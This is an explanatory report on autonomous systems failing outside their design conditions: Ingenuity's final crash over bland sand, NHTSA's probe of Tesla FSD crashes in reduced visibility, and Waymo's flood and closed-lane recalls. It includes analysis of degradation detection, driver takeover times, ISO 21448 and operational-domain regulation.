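JPL designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat, pebbly ground, which was enough for the five flights it originally planned. By late 2023, the helicopter had reached a part of Jezero Crater covered in steep, smooth sand ripples. On Flight 70, on 22 December, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet flown over. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) states that the system was not designed for such terrain, so the helicopter was in effect flying outside its operational design domain.

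There were warning signs on Flights 70 and 71. Travis Brown, the chief engineer, recalled at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that navigation was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though no more than on some earlier flights. On Flight 71, the trouble triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter hit the ground with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times the design limit, but seemed undamaged. A constant tilt error of one degree would take 38 seconds to produce that speed, so the errors on that flight were probably larger than in the example above.

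On Flight 71, the software detected that navigation was failing and started a landing, but it needed the failing velocity estimate to land gently. The fault response in the original design had a similar limitation. If the navigation computer missed 50 updates in a row, or a tenth of a second of data, a simpler estimator took over using only the inertial unit and the rangefinder. It could correct height but not sideways drift, so the helicopter had to land within a few seconds.

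Controllers planned Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timeline. Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and took pictures, then began its descent 19 seconds after takeoff. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could not find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Contact resumed the next day, and images that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

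In the 12 seconds between the loss of features and the end of the flight, a one-degree tilt error would have produced the 0.8 m/s velocity error calculated earlier, though the actual tilt error may have been different. Grip named the root cause as "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep local slopes. The software's motion estimates depended on the ground being flat, so over a steep ripple they could be wrong even when the software tracked points correctly.

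JPL thinks Ingenuity most likely landed on the slope of a ripple at high sideways speed, which made it pitch and roll abruptly. The sudden rotation overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so strongly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root. Power demand then rose too high, and communication stopped.

Grip cautioned that "multiple scenarios are viable with the available data", and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Flight data shows directly that the software ran short of features. The team inferred the high sideways speed from later photographs, in which marks in the sand suggest that the helicopter bounced and ploughed through it. The order of events around touchdown is least certain. Fatigue, or unnoticed damage from Flight 71, could have broken the blades just before landing.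 The team had already abandoned its first idea, that the blades broke when they hit the ground. When JPL presented these findings in December 2024, it promised a full NASA technical report within weeks.

The sand was only relatively featureless, and Ingenuity's tracker relied on small patches with strong contrast. A tracker that used fainter texture might have kept working longer. How much information the last images still contained is an open question, so the crash does not prove that the camera had reached a limit of the kind Majumdar and colleagues calculate.

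### What later designs change

The investigators recommended navigation that works over terrain with few features, and more robust handling of flight data when something goes wrong. One way to improve navigation over such terrain is to add measurements that do not depend on surface texture. *MarsLab* (2026), a simulator for Mars rovers, compared a program that used a single camera with one that also used depth measurements and wheel rotation. Heavy simulated dust made the single-camera program's position error almost eight times as large at a site with buildings, and in a rocky crater the program could no longer track its position. The other program's performance declined more gradually. A helicopter has no wheels, so it would need another way to measure its sideways motion.

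D'Angelo and colleagues tried the opposite approach and gave the camera something to track. Their drone can drop small objects on the floor or press a sponge against a wall to leave a mark. To decide when to do so, its software calculates how much information the Kalman filter has about the drone's state:

J = HᵀΣ⁻¹H + P⁻¹

H describes how the tracked points would shift in the image if the state changed, Σ is the assumed noise in the camera measurements, and P is the uncertainty of the prediction before the image arrives. From J, the software takes three numbers that measure how much information there is about position, one for each of three directions. If any of them falls below a threshold, the software flags suspected degradation. It clears the flag if the numbers recover within a set time, and otherwise treats the degradation as confirmed. It then returns to normal only after all three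 numbers have stayed above a higher threshold for a set time, so that brief fluctuations do not switch it back and forth.

In corridor tests, the method reduced position error by about 35%, though each configuration was run only five times. The drone flew using position data from external motion-capture cameras, so the tests do not show that it could have flown safely on the method's own estimate. The check would suit a case like Flight 72, where the number of usable points dropped. It would probably have missed the fault on Flight 6, because J does not directly include the mismatch between predicted and observed points, so an image with plenty of points and a wrong timestamp still counts as informative.

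JPL has also studied navigation for the Mars Science Helicopter, a proposed larger aircraft that would fly several kilometres at a time. JPL's project summary (2023) lists three aims: finding the helicopter's position by matching its images to maps made from orbit, coping better with poorly textured ground, and avoiding hazards when landing in unknown places. Map matching would remove the slow drift in position, but it also needs recognisable terrain. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) removes the assumption that the ground is flat, so that such a helicopter could fly over cliffs and craters. *MARTIAN* (2026) renders aerial views of Mars from orbital data to produce training images for learned methods.

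The next helicopters NASA plans to send are closer to Ingenuity. NASA announced the SkyFall mission in March 2026 and intends to launch it in late 2028 with three 5 kg aircraft. NASA's *SkyFall* lists flight software and autonomous navigation among the features the mission will reuse or adapt from Ingenuity. The helicopters will leave their descent stage in mid-air and fly down on their own, so no rover will have inspected the ground before their first landings. NASA is looking for flat, low-lying areas with few obstacles. Flat ground would suit software like Ingenuity's, but only if the ground also has enough pebbles or other texture to track.

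## Tesla's camera-only driver assistance in glare and fog

Unlike Ingenuity, which had nobody on board to take over when its camera ran short of usable data, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) has a driver. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. It detects the road and other vehicles using only cameras, which glare, fog or dust can impair. The driver is then supposed to take over, which works only if the driver notices the problem or the car warns them in time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes in which this safeguard appears to have failed.

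### The investigation

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to its degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, based on four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

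On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. The crashes caused one death and one injury. NHTSA must complete the analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, citing Reuters).

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, found that in the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The defect NHTSA alleges is FSD's failure to detect the poor view and warn the driver.

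Tesla's analysis found that the updated detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The update would probably not have changed the other six, and it might not have prevented the three. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. In a second document under the same title, NHTSA concludes that this could have led to under-reporting, and lists six more recent incidents that it plans to analyse. According to a June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, so its figures may undercount the most serious crashes. Hill and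 Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from federal crash records, because parts of them are redacted.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. By early December, NHTSA had neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

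### How software can detect an impaired camera

Tesla's detection system has included components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA asks for their training data, classification thresholds and error counts in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), so both are probably classifiers trained to recognise poor visibility.

The simplest methods measure the image itself. Fog reduces contrast, and glare saturates pixels, which means that they reach their maximum value and record no detail. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, compare each small block of the current image with the same block in the last clean image. Their software flags a block if more than half of its pixels are saturated and fewer than a fifth were saturated before. It also flags a block that has lost most of its texture:

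E_now < 0.35 × E_clean, and E_clean > τ

E measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. The threshold τ excludes the flattest 30% of blocks in the clean image, such as sky and bare road, because they had little texture to begin with. Without this threshold, the software could misclassify a patch of empty road as fog.

A single blank image may show dense fog or an empty road under a pale sky. Comparing it with an earlier image helps only if the earlier one was clear, and when a car has been in fog for some time, the earlier image is foggy too. Guo and Song's detector also flags some part of most clean images, and it does not flag rain.

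Software can also monitor its object detector's confidence scores, which tend to fall as the image gets worse. But a detector scores only the objects it finds, so a car completely hidden by glare produces no score. A neural network can also give high confidence scores for an image unlike anything in its training data.

Disagreement between successive images or between sensors can also be a sign of failure. If a vehicle vanishes from one image to the next without having had time to leave the lane, the image or the tracking is probably at fault. Radar can contradict a camera by still detecting a vehicle 60 m ahead when the image seems to show an empty road. A car without radar or lidar cannot make that comparison. It can compare its cameras with one another, but cameras facing the same low sun or fog may fail together (a common-cause failure).

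To test for unfamiliar input, the software uses a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from the lists for clean images. A large distance suggests that something is unusual, but the test does not look for a particular fault, so the cause may be an unusual scene seen through a working camera.

### How well detection works

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) compared several of these signals. Aher took images from a driving dataset and added twelve kinds of degradation, including fog, rain and glare, at severities from 0 to 1. He defined failure as the severity at which a standard object detector had lost 20% of its accuracy, and an early warning had to come at a lower severity.

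Neither the three measures of general image quality nor the detector's confidence gave early warning of failure, even though confidence had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. The test for unfamiliar input warned an average of 0.19 severity units before failure. Aher's monitor, a small network trained on the twelve kinds of degradation, warned 0.47 units before failure.

The monitor estimates the severity s of each degradation and combines the results into a health score:

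health = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × …

More dangerous degradations have larger exponents w, such as 1.65 for glare and 1.30 for fog. Glare with a severity of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.7^1.65, or about 0.56, which is below the critical threshold of 0.6. Fog of the same severity gives 0.63, which counts as degraded. Multiplying the terms lets one severe problem lower the score more than averaging them would.

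The lead of 0.47 is measured in units of severity, so it does not show how many seconds a driver would gain. It excludes glare because the object detector never lost 20% of its accuracy in the glare test. Airborne dust, which NHTSA names along with glare and fog, was not one of the twelve categories. On real photographs of fog, rain and snow, the monitor identified the weather with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each category) of 84.2%. The monitor judges each image separately, so it cannot use consecutive images to rule out a brief false alarm.

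False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A monitor that checks one image a second and wrongly flags one clean image in 10,000 would give a false warning about once every 2.8 hours. With a stricter threshold, it would give fewer of these false warnings but miss more real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla what changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it observed.

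### When the software drives on

If the detector misses the problem, the driving software has to plan from the poor image. Guo and Song tested three camera-only driving models, none of them Tesla's, that plan a path from images and information about the car's motion. They used recorded scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist ahead, and covered part of the image with simulated dirt or glare.

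When dirt on the image covered the road user, the share of plans from a model called AutoVLA that led to a collision rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. With the same dirt on the far side of the image, the share was 16.9%, which was not a significant change. A measure of average image quality would barely distinguish the two cases, although only the first made the plans more dangerous.

In scenes where AutoVLA collided only when dirt in the image hid the road user, 92% of its plans went farther than with a clean image, by 5.4 m on average, as if the road were empty. Impromptu-VLA also kept or raised its speed when the road user was hidden, while Qwen-Drive slowed down. In simulated fog, however, Qwen-Drive's collision rate rose by 8.7 percentage points from 2.4%. Fog made no significant difference in a separate set of scenes, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

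Sudden glare did less harm than lasting glare. When glare covered only the latest of AutoVLA's four input images, the collision rate did not change significantly, because the earlier images still showed the road user. Guo and Song used this result to design a repair that replaces lost parts of the image with the last clean view. In one set of scenes, the repair lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0% when dirt covered the road user in the image. However, the last clean view cannot show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after it was captured.

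These tests compared planned paths with the recorded movements of other road users, and no car drove the paths. They show one way camera-only software can lose track of a vehicle ahead and continue at speed, but they do not establish what FSD did in NHTSA's cases.

### Why a late warning fails

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handing control back to drivers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that found a mean of 2.72 seconds, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Data from four vehicle manufacturers gave a shorter mean of 1.14 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed around the mean will warn them too late.

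At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 64 m to stop, plus the distance it covers before the driver responds. The table shows how early a warning must come if the car is approaching a stationary vehicle.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (mean from manufacturers' data) | 34 m | 98 m | 3.3 s |
| 2.72 s (mean across studies) | 82 m | 146 m | 4.9 s |
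| 3.70 s (mean for young drivers on the phone in medium traffic) | 111 m | 175 m | 5.8 s |

With three seconds' warning, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond would start braking 8 m before the stationary vehicle and hit it at about 28 m/s. In fog with 50 m visibility, the same driver could stop in time only from about 49 km/h or less, even if the warning came as soon as the vehicle was visible.

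Liang and colleagues reviewed studies of Level 3 systems, which let the driver read or watch a video. An FSD driver should already be watching the road and may respond faster. But NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Drivers are especially likely to miss the impairment in glare, because a sun visor may let them see the road well while the camera cannot. NHTSA has also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements, such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", imply more capability than the system has.

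The form of the alert also affects how drivers respond. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), included in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers watching a video took control on average 2.42 seconds after a visual alert and 1.97 seconds after a visual alert with sound. At 30 m/s, a car travels 13.5 m in the 0.45 seconds between them. The standard deviation was about a second in both groups, so individual drivers varied by more than the difference between the alerts.

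Liang and colleagues found that takeovers are safer when a warning gives drivers some time to spare, but worse when it comes much too early. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

A car can also slow down by itself. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, version 15 of FSD improved speed control in bad weather in November 2026. Slowing down shortens both the distance the car travels before the driver responds and the braking distance, but the software must first detect the poor visibility.

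### The dispute over cameras

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons from its chief executive, Elon Musk. He argued that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to do the same. He also said Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more error than useful information.

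The comparison with human drivers supports the idea that cameras can be enough where people can see. It is weaker in dense fog, where people also struggle and have to slow down. Jalopnik replies that a car should use sensors that detect more than the human eye can, if they are available.

The noise problem is real. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software must either brake, perhaps for a false echo, or ignore an obstacle that may be real. In principle, an extra sensor cannot lower a controller's best possible performance, since the controller can ignore it. But software that combines the data badly can perform worse than good camera-only software, so Musk's claim depends on how well Tesla could have combined radar and camera data.

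Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", in messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). He argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made driving less safe. Electrek disputes this and says that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

Most large Chinese carmakers combine several types of sensor. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar now costs a few thousand yuan and that some cars priced at around 100,000 yuan now carry it. The article paraphrases a technical expert at a lidar manufacturer, who argues that unusual road conditions are rare across the industry but a certainty for the driver who meets them. The expert's company profits from selling lidar, but the argument explains why a good average safety record may not settle whether cameras alone are safe enough.

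Neither radar nor lidar solves the whole problem. Radar resolves direction poorly. Dense fog degrades lidar, although Jalopnik suggests that low visibility has little effect on lidar. Waymo's robotaxis, which combine cameras, lidar and radar, have also made serious errors.

In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the neural network receives raw values from the camera's light sensor, before other software compresses them into an ordinary image. That could preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas, but it could not recover detail from a pixel that had already reached its maximum, or remove fog or dust between the camera and the vehicle ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

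NHTSA has also requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects situations cameras miss. This is plausible, but Electrek has not seen the document, and the title alone does not prove what it contains.

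The nine crashes show that FSD could lose its view in fairly common conditions without warning the driver in time. They are much weaker evidence that the car needed radar, because a camera-only car with better degradation detection might have slowed down or handed control to the driver sooner. Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the crashes, which suggests that the camera images from those three contained usable signs of trouble. In the other six, the images may have lacked the necessary information, or the software may have failed to use it. FSD did not use radar, so there are probably no readings from the crashes to show whether radar would have detected the vehicle ahead.

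The crashes alone also do not establish a crash rate. A fair comparison with human drivers or multi-sensor cars would require knowing how far each group drove in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility.

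## Waymo's robotaxis at flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 robotaxis, which have nobody at the wheel to take over. They carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the argument over Tesla's camera-only approach does not apply to them. Waymo still recalled its cars three times in 2026, once over flooded roads and twice over closed freeway lanes. In the flood case, a car detected the water and drove into it anyway. Some cars entered closed lanes because they failed to recognise the closure, while others may have recognised it but prioritised avoiding something else.

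### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. Waymo describes the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the regulator of a defect. The car detected possibly impassable water, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but no one was hurt.

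Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The company owns all of them, so it could change how they operated without calling them in. The recall form limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

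Several explanations fit these facts. The software may have classified the water as shallow enough to cross, or it may have had no rule that required a stop. It may also have rated stopping in a 40 mph lane as more dangerous than continuing, because a vehicle behind could hit a stationary car. That would explain why the defect concerns only higher-speed roads, but it is a guess that nothing in Waymo's account confirms.

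Whether a car can cross a flooded road depends on the depth of the water, the speed of the current and the condition of the road underneath. A car's usual sensors measure none of these directly. A camera records the water's surface, radar waves reflect off it, and calm water can deflect a lidar pulse like a mirror. Yet small differences in depth matter. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars.

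Software can sometimes infer the depth of the water. If its map includes the height of the road and the sensors locate the water's edge, it can assume that the water's surface is level and subtract the height of the submerged road from the height at the edge. Where the road dips 60 cm below the edge, the water is 60 cm deep. This method fails if the flood has washed the road away, and it doesn't measure the current. How far the water reaches up another vehicle's wheels also indicates the depth at that spot.

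### When to stop for water of unknown depth

A car that cannot measure the depth can still make a reasonable decision if it can estimate the probability p that the water is too deep. The costs in this example are invented. An unneeded stop costs 1, a necessary stop costs nothing, and driving into deep water costs 50:

expected cost of driving on = 50 × p

expected cost of stopping = 1 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 1/51, or about 2%. Above that, the car should stop, even when the water is very likely to be shallow. Software that acted on the most likely depth would not stop the car until p reached 50%.

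The threshold depends on how much harm each outcome does. If the harm from an unneeded stop is 10 because another vehicle might hit the car from behind, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17%. If the harm from deep water is 500 because there is a passenger on board, and the harm from an unneeded stop is 1 again, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

Slowing down, as the car in San Antonio did, helps only if it lets the car observe the road better. Suppose that p is 10%, that slowing down carries a penalty of 0.1, and that deep water damages a slow car as much as a fast one.

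| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Drive on at normal speed | 5.0 |
| Slow down, then drive on regardless | 5.1 |
| Stop at once | 0.9 |
| Slow down, take a reading that is right 80% of the time, then choose | 1.0 |
| Slow down, take a reading that is right 95% of the time, then choose | 0.4 |

A "shallow" result from the less accurate reading lowers the chance of deep water from 10% to 2.7%. That is still above the threshold, so the car should stop whatever the result, and it gains nothing by slowing down for a reading that can't change the decision. The same result from the more accurate reading lowers the chance to 0.6%, and the car can cross.

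Waymo has not published what the car measured after it slowed down, or how far from the water it was when it detected it. From 40 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road needs about 40 m to stop. If the robotaxi detected the water from farther away, it had room to stop without any further measurement.

### Closed lanes on freeways

In the same month, Waymo's cars began driving into construction zones on freeways. The table combines two recall reports. Its account of the second comes from *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

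| Date (2026) | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation of the first thirteen entries. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both.

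These are different faults, even if the car's movements look the same. Suppose the planner is choosing between staying in its lane near a stopped vehicle, with an invented cost of 15, and moving into a lane that may be closed. The cost of moving over is the estimated probability of a closure multiplied by the penalty for entering one:

failure to recognise: 0.10 × 100 = 10

wrong priority: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

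In both cases, moving over appears to carry a lower expected penalty than staying, so the car enters the closed lane. In the first case, the penalty for entering is reasonable, but the software gives the closure too low a probability. Better recognition that raised the probability to 0.9 would raise the expected penalty to 90 and keep the car out. In the second case, the software is almost certain that the lane is closed, so better recognition would not change the decision, and the engineers would have to raise the penalty. They need the car's internal records to tell the two cases apart, because a video of the car shows only where it went.

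Wrong priorities can also cause a car to make a mistake after it has responded correctly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went out. The cars had evidently detected something that required a stop, so a failure to see the bus is an unlikely explanation.

A collision at an intersection suggests a third kind of fault, in how software stores what the sensors detect. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An instruction to wait still applies when the officer is out of view, so a state estimator has to keep it in memory until there is evidence that the officer has withdrawn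 it. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

Five of the six Phoenix entries occurred on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fault that would affect one human driver can affect many robotaxis. This resembles a common-cause failure, but across vehicles instead of sensors.

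### The June remedy and the November ban

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips after the May entries and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update addressed both faults by helping the cars recognize construction zones better and give them higher priority over other hazards. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one.

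Another part of the update makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing is more useful here than at a flood, where deep water can carry away even a slow car. It gives the sensors more time to detect cones, signs and workers, and reduces the harm if the car hits something. At 35 mph, a car has 29% of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph.

In the published record, the cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Wilkins reports that Waymo made another software change on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three more cars entered a coned-off section three days later. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports three such entries on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, which may or may not be the three that Waymo dates to 9 November. On 6 November, another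 Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". A spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May entries. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

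Waymo then paused its freeway service everywhere. Outside California, the pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy yet, so it kept the vehicles off freeways as an interim one. It reported no collisions or injuries in closed lanes.

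After the June recall, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had tried quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, and that further incidents had followed each time. In his view, a company that put safety first would have started a thorough investigation after the first Phoenix entry on 11 April, without waiting for five more. He acknowledged that Waymo had not disclosed whether it did so. Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in a rigorous process.

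The November entries support Koopman's criticism because they show that the June remedy was not enough, but the remedy may still have reduced the rate of entries. There were thirteen entries in April and May and eleven in October and November, and comparing these counts requires knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. If they passed three times as many in the autumn, the rate fell by more than two-thirds.

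### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

As far as Waymo's filings show, no sensor broke in any of these incidents. Traditional safety engineering for vehicle electronics focuses on malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a short circuit, which the international standard ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022, covers a system that works as built but is inadequate for its surroundings.

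The standard distinguishes two kinds of inadequacy. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit of the system, such as a camera's limited range or a classifier's inability to recognise an unusual sign. An insufficiency of specification means that the designers described the correct behaviour wrongly or incompletely. Either can remain harmless for years until the vehicle encounters a triggering condition, a specific feature of a situation that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

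The Phoenix entries fit the first category because the cars did not recognize ramp-closure signs well enough. The triggering condition was a closed ramp. Too low a penalty for entering a closed lane would be an insufficiency of specification. The flood could fit either category or both, because the car may have misjudged the water's depth or correctly followed an inadequate rule for uncertain depths. Either way, the triggering condition was a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

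ISO 21448 also divides the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a dry, open road on which the developers have tested the car | Area 2: a flooded higher-speed road, after the San Antonio incident |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unusual sign that nobody has tested but the car handles correctly | Area 3: a layout of cones that nobody has tested and the car misreads |

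Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can analyse and test known hazards directly, but they have to search for unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances or randomly varying simulated scenes. Each discovery moves a situation from area 3 to area 2. Waymo's software already had some way of classifying water as possibly impassable, so its engineers knew about floods in general. It is unclear whether they had considered this response on a 40 mph road.

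Structured analysis can find some hazards before any car encounters them. Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply a list of prompt words to each function of a system. Their prompts for whole vehicles include omission, commission and incorrect. When the function is stopping for water, omission means driving into a deep flood, commission means stopping for a harmless puddle, and incorrect could mean slowing down when the car should stop, as happened in San Antonio. Analysts can use the prompts to identify possible failures, but not to estimate how often they will occur.

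### Narrowing the operational design domain

Waymo's interim remedy for floods used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on higher-speed roads from the operational design domain. It did not improve the cars' ability to handle water. Under ISO 21448, restricting operation to avoid known hazardous situations is one accepted way to reduce risk. Software that could tell passable water from impassable water would move some of those situations into area 1, the standard's category for known situations that are not hazardous.

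The restriction relies on facts that Waymo can obtain in advance, such as a rain forecast and the location of low-lying roads, instead of the depth of the water ahead, which the car cannot measure. It can keep a car away from a flood that its sensors would misjudge. But forecasts and maps are only rough guides to where water will collect. A blocked drain, for example, can flood a street that no map marks as risky. If the limits are too loose, a car will still encounter a flood, and if they are too strict, passengers will lose a service that could have run safely.

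By early May, a Waymo in Austin had already made the opposite error from the one in San Antonio. It stopped on a wet road at water that human drivers in the next lane drove through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today.

When a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo's cars caused problems by stopping. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. He could no longer reach Waymo's support staff, perhaps because too many people were calling.

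Some caution was justified, since water was reportedly about three feet deep in one district and firefighters rescued two people stranded in cars elsewhere in the city. But a stopped robotaxi can delay other traffic, including emergency vehicles, and when many stop at once, the same remote staff must handle them all. An unneeded stop therefore does more harm in a citywide storm than at a single flooded road. This means the risk should be higher before a car already on the road stops, and it strengthens the case for taking the fleet off the road before the storm arrives.

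The Machine Record, an incident registry, reports in *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. The cars still on the streets were enough to cause traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. It acted earlier before the next storm, announcing a pause from 23 November based on the forecast alone, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

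### What the rules require

In California, the operational design domain is part of a company's permission to operate. The state's 2018 deployment rules require an applicant to describe the domain, certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it, and identify common conditions, such as fog, wet roads or construction zones, in which the cars cannot operate reliably. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the DMV approved a larger domain for the company on 21 November 2025. In the letter, Waymo asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger domain.

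The DMV can also narrow the domain. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it imposed the freeway ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. A freeway ban is easy to enforce because a car can identify a freeway from its map. A limit based on flooding is harder to apply because someone has to judge where and when the risk is too high.

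A federal recall, by contrast, begins after a manufacturer or the regulator has identified a defect. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged Waymo's weather and map restrictions as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final remedy. So restricting where and when the cars drive can contain a defect temporarily, but it did not complete this recall.

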